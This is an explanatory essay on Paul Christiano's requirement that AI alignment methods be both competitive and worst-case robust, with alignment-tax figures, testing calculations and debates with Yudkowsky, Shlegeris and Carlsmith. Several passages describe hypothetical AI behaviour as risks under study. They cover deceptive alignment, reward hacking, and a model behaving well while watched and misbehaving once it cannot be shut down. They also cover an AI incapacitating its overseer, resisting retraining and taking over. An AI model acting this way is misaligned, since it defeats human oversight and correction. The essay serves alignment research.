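# Requiring AI alignment techniques to be both competitive and worst-case robust

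## What does the standard require of an alignment method?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers and users intend. Since 2017 the researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an alignment method should count as a solution only if it both rules out catastrophic misbehaviour in the worst plausible case and adds little to the cost of building the system.

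According to the interview podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to do alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, and he returned as its executive director in August 2026.

His April 2018 definition of alignment is narrow, in that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that goes out to buy you apples because it thinks you like them, when you actually prefer oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. A system can therefore be aligned but incompetent or, in the worrying case, competent but misaligned.

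The worrying case can arise because of how developers train these systems, which are neural networks. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well on a large set of examples. The score constrains only the network's average behaviour on those examples, so many different networks can earn the same score and still act differently in other situations. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift. As *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out, adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training score gives only an average-case guarantee, which lapses once deployment differs from training.

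Christiano illustrated this in 2018 with a thought experiment in which aliens run human evolution to produce a mathematician, then give alien mathematics problems to a group of captive humans. After the aliens spend a few generations removing anyone who refuses, every human they test solves every problem they are given. The aliens might conclude that humans faithfully solve problems, but perhaps the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently at the first chance of escape. The aliens could not tell the difference by testing behaviour in captivity.

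### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano set out his standard on 6 February 2017 in an essay on research directions for the field. He wanted algorithms that are "secure, competitive, and scalable", and he asked readers to challenge the strong versions of these requirements rather than quietly accept weaker ones.

By "secure," Christiano meant that a method should work even in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary. The system must never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did not require that the system never fail, since no learning system does well on every possible input. For example, if a coding assistant receives a corrupted file and writes a program that crashes, the method that trained it can still count as secure. But if the file prompts the assistant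 to hide a back door in the program for its own later use, the method has failed, even if only one file in a billion has that effect.

A year later Christiano called these two outcomes benign and malign failures, and admitted that the line between them is not always crisp. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but the search then optimizes for a slightly wrong target, and the result can be as bad as if the system were malicious. Christiano hoped the line would be sharper for systems built to accept correction than for systems that optimize a guess about what people want, but he called this hope highly speculative.

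"Competitive" means that the aligned system is about as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. He noted that one can always avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much efficiency and capability a method sacrifices. A competitive method needs no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation. It also lets developers use any technique. A method that works only if the AI avoids some technique X is not competitive in general, however modest X seems today, because the best systems may come to depend on X.

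A "scalable" method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful. Christiano's example of a method that does not scale is training an agent on a reward function that only approximates what its designers want. A weak agent pursues the approximation in roughly the intended way, but a sophisticated one is likely to find where it differs from what the designers intended. He thought the scalability requirement probably ruled out any approach built on hand-written reward functions. Scalability also overlaps with competitiveness, because if a method breaks every time the learner improves, someone has to pay for the research to repair it.

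### What sublinear overhead means

In a parenthesis Christiano made "competitive" more precise. He would consider a strategy a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Write $C$ for the cost of the unaligned system and $A(C)$ for the extra cost of aligning it. The condition is then

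$$\frac{A(C)}{C} \to 0 \quad \text{as } C \text{ grows.}$$

If alignment costs $C^{0.8}$, the ratio is $C^{-0.2}$, which is 10% at $C = 10^5$ and 1% at $C = 10^{10}$. Spending on alignment still rises from $10^4$ to $10^8$, but that is a factor of $10^4$, while the system's cost rises by a factor of $10^5$. A method that always doubles the cost has a ratio of 100% at every size, so it fails the condition. Two further cases in the last columns below show what the condition leaves open.

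| Cost of unaligned system | Overhead $C^{0.8}$ | Overhead $C$ (always doubles) | Overhead $0.01\,C$ | Overhead $1000\,C^{0.8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 10% | 100% | 1% | 10,000% |
| $10^{10}$ | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000% |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

A flat 1% overhead fails the condition as written, though almost any developer would accept it. The method in the last column passes, but it would be far too expensive for every system in the table. The sublinear condition limits how the overhead grows but ignores constant factors, and a developer deciding whether to adopt a method cares about both. Christiano later considers the constant in *My research methodology* (2021), where he imagines having shown on paper that aligned training is harder only by some bounded amount. It would then matter a great deal whether the bound is 1.01 or 101 times the cost of unaligned training,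 and he expected that only experiments could settle this.

How the overhead scales depends on how much reliability each extra unit of effort adds. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* gives cryptography as a favorable case, because the resources an attacker needs grow exponentially with the defender's. If the attacker's work doubles with each unit of the defender's effort, holding off an attacker a million times stronger takes about 20 more units. If the attacker's work grew only as the square of the defender's effort, the defender would need a thousand times as much effort. According to the essay, nobody yet knows how reliability in alignment depends on the resources used to train and run a model.

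### The 2021 restatement

Four years after the first essay, Christiano put the standard in a form that researchers could apply directly to a proposal. He called an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He set out to find competitive machine-learning algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to egregious misalignment.

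Judging whether a method is competitive requires a specific system to compare it with, so Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a specified training method with no safety measures. In one of his benchmarks, an AI observes the world through cameras and issues commands to motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of commands, and a second model to predict how people would rate the resulting video. In use, the system searches for plans whose predicted video gets a high rating. An aligned method has to match what this system can do. The benchmark is not worst-case robust, because its search might find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that people see a pleasing but false video.

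A proposal therefore fails if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or ends up uncompetitive. Scalability is no longer a separate requirement, because a story in which a stronger learner breaks the method is already one of these stories. Christiano worked by alternating between inventing proposals and inventing such stories.

How strict the standard is depends heavily on what "plausible" means. Christiano considered a failure story plausible until someone showed that it contradicted itself or something known about the world, and he was willing to consider quite exotic ones. A commenter under *My research methodology* compared this standard with four others, ordered from least to most demanding. In the first, a developer is satisfied with an account of how the scheme works. In the second, failure must not be the most likely outcome. The third is Christiano's,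 which requires that nobody can find a plausible failure after hard thought. The fourth replaces "plausible" with "logically and physically possible", and the fifth requires a written argument, premise by premise, that the scheme will not fail. Christiano answered that he saw little difference between the third and fourth. He thought the line need not be firm, as long as the best remaining failure story keeps getting less believable until it is obviously absurd.

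Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety even for a method that passed. At best he foresaw some convincing arguments plus "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". So although the standard is very demanding about what a method must withstand, the way of checking whether a method meets it is rather informal. A method could pass for a while simply because nobody had yet thought of the right failure story.

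### Three senses of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" covers different things in these texts, and a method can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

In one sense, a finished network is worst-case robust if no input, including one picked by an adversary, would make it try to cause harm. The 2017 definition of "secure" uses this sense when it forbids harmful responses to bad inputs. Christiano's 2018 writing on worst-case performance also uses it, with the goal of a model that never gives an output that a capable overseer would recognize as catastrophic.

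Another sense of "worst case" covers everything a network might learn, before it has been trained. Christiano observed in 2021 that most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on empirical facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how they change with scale. He wanted a training method that works however those facts turn out, whether the network comes to think in roughly human concepts or predicts human behaviour by simulating something close to atoms. This is the main sense in *My research methodology*. The requirement applies to the training method, so even checking one network on every possible input could not satisfy it, because the next network trained the same way might have learned something else.

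The last sense of "worst case" concerns how the world turns out: how fast AI advances, which techniques come to dominate, and who attacks the systems and with what resources. The "least convenient world" of 2017 is a worst case in this sense. The 2021 text keeps some of this sense, since Christiano saw an advantage of his approach in that an algorithm might work even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive.

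The full standard is that no input should make the trained system try to cause a catastrophe, however the world might plausibly change and whatever the network might plausibly learn from the training method. Ordinary training optimizes only average performance on one set of examples, for one network, in the world as it was when the developers collected the data.

In computer science, a worst case is typically a particular object that can be written down in full, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. The worst cases here are stories about the world, which nobody can specify that completely. Christiano conceded that this was "a real, big divergence" from traditional theory, though he thought it was usually a difference of degree. He pointed out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*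 argues that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them, which leads to mistakes about when the assumption is warranted.

### The alignment tax

Researchers usually discuss the competitiveness requirement under the name "alignment tax", meaning the extra resources an aligned system needs, or the capability it loses, compared with an unaligned one. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano popularized the term, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists a page that Yudkowsky published on 22 February 2017, sixteen days after Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky focused on time. He predicted that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that had the same ideas and computing power but cut every corner. The careful project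 would therefore need at least three years if the other needed two, and at least twelve if the other needed ten.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that Christiano gave on 29 August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He said that people can find ways to pay it, for instance by persuading developers or by coordinating so that everyone pays, or researchers can reduce it by making algorithms easier to align. The tax applies to alignment in his narrow sense. Rohin Shah, summarizing the talk under *AI alignment landscape*, noted that Christiano attached no tax to making AI systems competent.

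At one extreme, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, there is no alignment tax, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system eliminates all of its performance. Between these extremes, the size of the tax depends on what one counts. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, split the tax into parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

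A performance tax is a loss of capability against an unaligned baseline. Leike proposed to measure it in computing power, by asking how much more the aligned model must spend on each answer to recover the baseline's score. If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If one task in ten needs the best of four answers, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (That figure is right if the four answers come on top of a discarded first attempt. If the first attempt counts as one of the four, the extra cost is 30%.)

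Development taxes are the money and effort spent aligning a model, including researchers' time and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time between having a raw model and having one aligned enough to release. At OpenAI, this had fallen from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three.

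Leike's categories fare differently under Christiano's sublinear condition. A fixed development cost passes easily because its share of the total shrinks as models get more expensive. Generating every answer twice never passes, because the extra cost grows in proportion to use. The development cost stays fixed only while the old technique keeps working, and Leike warned that at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques. This is Christiano's scalability problem, and it would mean paying to develop new techniques.

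AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates training today's best systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because getting it right would probably take longer. Neither scheme has a separate heading for restricted design choices. Their effect is the hardest on Christiano's list to measure, because a ban on a technique doesn't reduce competitiveness until everyone else is using that technique.

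The acceptable tax also depends on the system's job. Leike pointed out that an AI that does alignment research doesn't compete for customers. If its work would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Christiano's condition is the same for every job, because he wanted methods that developers could use for any system they might otherwise build.

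Machine-learning researchers at first measured the tax mostly as lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On coding problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, so their tax was negative. On a word-prediction test, the prompt imposed a small tax at every size. OpenAI researchers warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. They classed training on human ratings as a low-tax technique because, although it lowered performance at first, they reversed most of the losses by mixing some of the original training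 data back in. They also found that the cost of the alignment work was modest compared with that of the original training.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) compares four open-weight models with copies edited to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. This isolates what an existing model loses by refusing. Christiano instead compares an aligned system with the best system anyone could have built without safety measures. That system may be a different model altogether, one that nobody can produce by editing weights.

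The methods measured are also not worst-case robust. Christiano concluded in 2021 that training on human feedback could not handle the worst plausible situation, so InstructGPT's low alignment tax is the tax for better behaviour in ordinary use, and gives little indication of how high it would be for a worst-case robust method.

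## Why require low cost, and why require worst-case reliability?

In 2017 Christiano argued separately for low cost and worst-case reliability. He gave two arguments for low cost, one about how researchers fool themselves and one about how developers compete.

### Cost estimates and wishful thinking

Researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but Christiano argued that if it isn't, they will find it very hard to tell how uncompetitive it is. Suppose a method is safe only if the AI never keeps private notes between the steps of a task. Developers might lose 2% of the system's usefulness or nearly all of it, depending on how heavily future systems rely on private notes, which nobody knows yet. A researcher who has spent a year on the method will be tempted to guess 2%. Researchers can avoid having to guess by accepting only competitive methods.

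Christiano wanted methods to work with a very wide range of AI techniques for a similar reason. Researchers can't test a method on techniques that don't exist yet, but a method that works with every technique they can foresee seems more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it shows only that someone who predicts a 20% alignment tax today could be badly wrong, not that a 20% tax would be unacceptable. The test is also less clear-cut than it looks, since Christiano expected that only experiments could settle the size of a method's constant overhead. And if every known method turns out to have substantial overhead, researchers will still have to compare uncertain estimates.

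### Why nobody can pay alone

A developer that adopts a costly alignment method on its own falls behind developers that don't. By default, the most efficient systems then come from whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Christiano thought governments might prevent this by requiring enough investment in alignment or by restricting which systems companies may deploy. But he called domestic enforcement of such rules "already a huge headache", and a country that held back its own industry would risk falling behind a less careful one. Since a higher added cost of alignment makes any agreement harder to reach and keep, he wanted researchers to make that cost as low as possible.

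Christiano put the point more strongly in an October 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He meant more than arms races between states. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, he argued, cautious people could keep to their own resources and develop AI as slowly as they liked. In reality, those whose technology advances faster gain a larger share of resources, many of which are still unclaimed. A country ten years ahead of its rival would expand into space first and end up with more of it, even if the two never fought.

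Christiano qualified this almost at once. He said most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rivals. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. By that estimate, competition would account for about two thirds of the problem, so "the only reason" is too strong.

Besides costing money, caution can limit what people use an AI for. In the same interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a wide range of things the AI could do for them, while a less careful rival keeps those options.

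A modest cost can have a large effect if it recurs every year. Suppose two developers start with equal resources. The careless one doubles its resources every year, and the careful one grows by only 80% because it spends a fifth of its annual gain on alignment. The careless developer is 2.9 times as large after ten years and 8.2 times as large after twenty. If the share spent on alignment instead starts at a fifth and falls by 13% a year, roughly as it would if alignment cost $C^{0.8}$ and $C$ doubled annually, the careless developer never gets more than about 2.2 times as large. This is a good reason to care, as Christiano did, about whether the fraction spent on alignment shrinks as systems grow.

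A developer with a long lead could accept a high alignment tax and still stay ahead. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that such a lead was conceivable but unlikely. He expected the first developers of very capable AI to be in a world already full of AI almost as good, with little room to slow down and no chance to be picky about how they used their systems.

He also considered whether people should work on coordination instead of on more competitive methods. How people behave (how much they invest and whether they can reach agreements) seemed to him a larger source of uncertainty about the outcome than how much technical research they do in advance. But behavior is also harder to change. Increasing advance research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", he said, while a similarly large change in behavior would be an epic project.

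### How much could society pay?

The coordination argument can hold even if society will accept some loss of efficiency. Christiano himself wrote in 2017 that society would ultimately be able and willing to do so. In a December 2022 Slack discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, he said he expected alignment to receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they looked significant but rather subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario.

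These percentages are shares of total investment, so the overhead is higher than the percentage, especially at the top of the range. If half of all investment goes to alignment, developers spend as much on alignment as on everything else combined, a 100% overhead. At 5%, the overhead is about 5.3%. Some of the money would pay for research, so not all of it would be available for running a costly method.

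Alfour expected only 1–5%. He also thought funders would struggle to recognize useful work, and outsiders would struggle to tell spending on alignment from spending meant to save face after a small accident. The two also disagreed about what evidence would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano described an experiment in which an AI behaves well while its overseer can correct it, then incapacitates the overseer as soon as it can, with no failed attempts first. He thought the leading developers would find this compelling. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade them, and he expected an AI in the real world to wait until it was strong enough to succeed.

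In August 2026 Christiano still expected only limited delays, writing in *Returning to ARC* that even a great effort to buy time would probably yield months or years, not decades. He thought that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and less likely than not to happen. He also expected much of any time gained to be spent on immediate threats, because people's attention would be scarce and their responses chaotic.

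These numbers are all one person's guesses, not records of what companies have actually paid. Taken at face value, they suggest that developers could afford a method with a 20% overhead if the risks looked serious, but that a method needing five more years of development would probably arrive too late. Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need two extra years if it would otherwise take four or more, and that alone would use up the whole delay Christiano expected in his median bad case. The coordination argument therefore supports limits on the money and time a method adds, probably with a tighter limit on time, but it doesn't support requiring a tax near zero.

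In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says, roughly, that people have solved the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. He deliberately leaves out "fully competitive safety", which would mean being able to keep scaling safely, all the way to the most powerful AI agents anyone could ever build, while keeping up with extremely incautious rivals. This would require an extremely low alignment tax.

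Carlsmith asks only for "adequately competitive safety", meaning that safe development is competitive enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control. One of his reasons is that nearly everyone has an incentive to avoid losing control of their AI. Incautious developers may become more careful as they learn more about the risks, or may adopt safety techniques that others share. He also expects the first safe superintelligent systems to help with the remaining problems, including making the next generation safe. If those systems try their hardest and can't find a way to scale further safely, he sees little reason to think that humans planning years earlier would have found one.

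Carlsmith accepts that this kind of solution might not be enough. A careful developer might have too little power compared with its reckless rivals, or its method might be too slow for an ongoing race. His standard better describes what people ultimately need, but it is hard to use for judging a proposal years in advance. A researcher would have to predict both how much the method will disadvantage a developer and how much disadvantage the competition will allow, and Christiano thought researchers would get these predictions wrong. Christiano hasn't dropped the requirement. Answering a comment on *Returning to ARC*, he explained that existing methods "break down" when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

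In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris uses an analogy with cryptography to explain why researchers require alignment methods to be competitive. These researchers assume that there will be no useful global coordination, though he writes that most of them don't believe this. On this view, they are making a worst-case assumption about politics rather than about neural networks. The inventors of public-key cryptography likewise asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message, though they knew that usually nobody was listening. A method that works under the pessimistic assumption also works when things are easier.

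### Foresight, speed and adversaries

Christiano's first 2017 argument for worst-case reliability resembles his honesty argument about cost. When the future is uncertain, researchers can easily decide that a method might work out fine. They make this mistake less often if they have to explain why the method would work even in the worst case, rather than point out that it has worked so far.

He also worried about speed. People are used to technology that changes slowly enough for them to notice a problem, think about it and fix it. Powerful AI may arrive during or after a period of much faster progress, when they may not have time to do this.

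Some researchers reply that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, as engineers do when a bridge falls and they build a better one. Christiano agrees with much of this. In the discussion with Conjecture, he said that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (an AI getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend) in the laboratory before it became dangerous. He gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deceptive alignment, if it turns out to be a problem. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later.

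Trial and error works only if developers survive the errors, notice them and can still act on what they learn. *Returning to ARC* describes how these conditions could fail. Developers train an AI to avoid penalties for bad behaviour, and it learns to cheat where nobody will penalize it. Developers who detect the cheating will take back control and retrain the AI, so it has a reason to stop them from doing either. Christiano thinks very powerful and widely deployed systems could probably stop them permanently. He also doubts that watching smaller failures will suggest a remedy. In his view, nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that would try to take over a government.

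His remaining argument in 2017 was that real adversaries exist. Insecure software is tolerable when machines control modest sums under close human supervision, but much less so when they are mainly responsible for enforcing the law. He worried less about human hackers than about a future in which anyone with money could launch attacks and use them to earn more money. And if machine learning is insecure and nearly all software uses it, it becomes hard to write any secure software.

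### How much can testing establish?

A simple calculation shows how far ordinary testing falls short. Suppose a system fails catastrophically with probability $p$ on each decision, and developers test it on $n$ independent cases drawn from the same distribution as the cases it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that they can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

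$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a thousand clean trials, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Now consider a system that makes $10^9$ consequential decisions a year, and suppose its operators will tolerate one catastrophe in ten years. The tolerable failure rate is one in $10^{10}$, and to establish it they need

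$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-10}} = 3\times 10^{10}$$

trials without a single failure. This is as many decisions as the system would make in thirty years of normal use. If a person took one minute to check each result, the checking would take about 250,000 working years.

Even this tolerance is lenient. At a rate of exactly one in $10^{10}$, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 63%. If the operators want a 95% chance of a catastrophe-free decade, they need about $6\times 10^{11}$ trials without a failure. For decisions where individual failures do little harm, average performance may be good enough.

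Automated trials at one cent each would cost about $300 million for the lenient target, which a large developer might be willing to pay. But the calculated bound assumes that test cases resemble real ones, and spending more doesn't make that true. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has good evidence that nobody can shut it down any more, and no test provides such evidence. The model then passes every trial, and the bound keeps falling as $n$ grows, while the failure rate in use could be anything. This is plausible, since according to *Returning to ARC*, AI systems are already fully aware that developers are evaluating them.

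An adversary breaks the assumption in another way. If a model fails on one input in $10^{12}$, then $3\times 10^{10}$ random trials have about a 3% chance of finding a failure. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and can reuse any input that works. For such reasons, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe without first finding an input that causes it.

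### Practical reasons for studying the worst case

In *My research methodology*, Christiano also suggested that a worst-case standard might be easier to work with, even though it is harder to meet. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often much faster than finding out how the algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can propose and reject algorithms more quickly. They can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm is supposed to work there too. And because they have considered a very wide range of possible failures, their algorithm depends less on forecasts.

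Critics find the toy cases unrealistic. Christiano's stories include networks that simulate low-level physics or deduce conclusions from a fixed list of axioms, and real networks are unlikely to be so tidy. He agreed, but expected powerful models to do many things that resemble these simple kinds of thinking. He had seen no alignment scheme that worked only if the model was complex, so he doubted that a scheme that fails on simple models would succeed on complicated ones. He thought it more likely that a scheme would work on simple models and fail on messy ones, in which case his method would begin with the simple models and then move on to the messy ones.

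Commenters on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about whether worst cases are easier to study. One called the worst case the second-simplest assumption a researcher can make, after the assumption that the problem never comes up. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, countered that assuming the worst about everything usually makes a machine-learning problem impossible, because no learning method does well on every possible set of data. Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the situation to treat as worst-case, and they have many options.

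The disagreement is partly about two different tasks. If $f(\theta, x)$ measures how well a system with settings $\theta$ does in situation $x$, then its worst result can never be better than its average:

$$\min_x f(\theta,x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x[f(\theta,x)].$$

A system that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average, but not the other way round. Analysing the worst case can be simpler, because a researcher needs to find only one bad $x$ and can ignore how often it occurs. But building a system that is acceptable in the worst case is harder than building one that is acceptable on average. Christiano's practical arguments are about the analysis, and they help a developer only if an acceptable system exists.

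Whether a system can be reliable in the worst case depends on what it has to do. A commenter replying to Steinhardt conceded that good predictions are impossible in the worst case but said that low regret is a sensible goal. Regret measures how much worse a learner does than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. The commenter hoped that a robot not deliberately murdering you would be a similarly sensible goal, "though it remains to be seen if it's feasible". Christiano's requirement is of this kind, since it permits mistakes in bad situations but not attempts to do harm.

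### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two arguments for worst-case thinking that people often treat as one. The first applies when something is optimizing against you. If ten people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably look for a plan whose danger they will miss. The fact that only a tiny fraction of possible plans are disastrous doesn't protect them, because the AI is searching for one of those plans.

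The other argument applies when training happens to produce bad networks most of the time. Gradient descent does not search for hostile models. If half of the networks it might find are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk depends on how common dangerous networks are, since a network that nobody trains can't hurt anyone. Shlegeris wrote the post because he noticed that he had been mixing up the two arguments.

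The distinction weakens part of Christiano's case. Hostile attackers and misaligned AI systems are good reasons to want a finished model that is safe on every input, but they don't justify demanding a training method that is safe whatever neural networks learn, because nothing is searching for the most harmful thing a network could learn. For that demand, Christiano has to rely on his other arguments, that nobody can forecast what networks will learn and that a method built for pessimistic assumptions also works under more optimistic ones. These are reasons to adopt pessimistic assumptions while doing research, and someone can accept them while expecting things to go much better.

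Shlegeris lists further reasons, including one about where effort does the most good. If the chance of success $P$ follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in how much alignment progress people have made compared with how hard the problem is, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50%. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for situations worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should prepare for better ones. Steinhardt added that the best choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. If they are all preparing for the 50% case, a newcomer may do more good by preparing for a worse one.

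Another reason is that the chances of many unlikely failures add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team that labels training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. He also mentions the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go better than they do.

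How to answer the objection that a failure is far-fetched depends on why one requires worst-case reliability. If the concern is that an AI is searching for harmful actions, the strangeness of an action is little reason to dismiss it. If the concern is what training usually produces, the two sides should argue about how common the bad outcomes are. A researcher who adopted the worst-case assumption to get a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working.

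### Is catastrophic misalignment a "strange" failure?

Christiano also needed a reason to think a worst-case standard isn't hopeless. The original version of *My research methodology* called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid however the empirical facts turned out.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this was a bizarre description of something both men considered the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He worried that newcomers to the field might conclude that a large model trained to please human raters would be safe unless someone added unusual extra code. He thought any simple scheme that Christiano could write down in full at the time would lead to the failure automatically. He rejected the comparison with an ordinary security bug because nobody could yet show in concrete detail what code that avoids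 the failure would look like.

Christiano reworded the passage, though he still felt fine about what he had said, and explained it with an analogy. Suppose someone unzips a malicious file and the computer starts recording every keystroke and sending the record to a remote server. He would call this a strange and extreme failure, which well-written software should prevent regardless of how compression works, even though it is, in a sense, what happens by default without extensive countermeasures. He argued that few failures are so clearly different from what people want that they can hope to prevent them even in the worst case, and added that this doesn't make such failures easy to avoid.

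Another commenter argued that most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but finished bridges rarely do, because engineers don't pick designs at random. A reply pointed out that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and nobody in AI alignment could sketch the equivalent. Christiano said that if someone asked him whether engineers could make a bridge that survives every worst case, his gut response would be "why would that be possible?", because a sufficiently heavy load will break any bridge. But if he wrote a program and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable design mistake.

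The analogy makes the goal seem more reasonable, but it is weak evidence that anyone can reach it. Programmers know a lot about writing a program that unzips files safely, but Yudkowsky said the equivalent knowledge for neural networks was missing. Christiano was confident that this knowledge could be found, but acknowledged that his confidence rested on intuition.

The exchange also shows that his overall optimism depended little on finding a worst-case method. He thought new alignment technology might remove 25–50% of the total risk, and he was far more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky. But he traced more of their disagreement to whether "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, which he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

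## Why demand both at once, and what happens if one is dropped?

Either demand is easy to meet alone, but finding one method that meets both is hard. A developer who cares only about safety can build something as limited as a spreadsheet, while one who cares only about low cost can train the most capable model it can afford and do no alignment work.

A safe system also has to be useful to make anyone safer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers the proposal to do nothing, which can't directly cause a catastrophe but has no effect on the AI that everyone else is building. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to its own proposal, getting useful work from models trained to predict, and concludes that the approach reduces existential risk only if it is competitive as well as safe. A safe system has to replace a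 dangerous one or reduce the danger in some other way, such as by helping with later alignment research, which it could do even if it had no customers.

This is a good argument for having two requirements, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be. Suppose researchers asked instead for a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at no more than 20% extra cost. The spreadsheet would still fail, and so would the ordinary model unless someone could show it was already that safe. Christiano has to justify the strict versions with his separate arguments about foresight, adversaries and competition.

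### How a limit on cost widens the worst case

Suppose a delivery company plans its routes with a program whose rules people wrote and can read. Its engineers can go through the rules to argue that the program is safe. A rival then trains a neural network by trial and error, and the network's routes use 15% less fuel. If the first company has to keep up, it will probably need a network too. Its safety argument must then cover whatever the network has learned, even if nobody can read it.

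More generally, let $M(t)$ be the set of models that a training technique $t$ might plausibly produce, and let $H(m)$ be the harm that model $m$ could do after developers have applied their alignment method. A method that works with only one technique $t_0$ has to keep $H$ low across $M(t_0)$. A method that works with every technique in a larger set $T$ has to keep it low across all the models that any of them might produce, and

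$$\max_{m \in M(t_0)} H(m) \;\le\; \max_{t \in T}\, \max_{m \in M(t)} H(m).$$

Adding a technique to $T$ can worsen the worst case but can never improve it. Christiano's 2017 version of competitiveness makes $T$ very large, because he wanted developers to be free to use any technique.

The 2021 version is slightly less strict. A method has to match the performance of an unaligned benchmark but doesn't have to work the same way, so the delivery company could use a readable program if it found one that saved as much fuel. It would have a problem if no readable program performed as well. Fixing one benchmark at a time also gives researchers fewer models to consider, though they have to start again if a different technique takes the lead.

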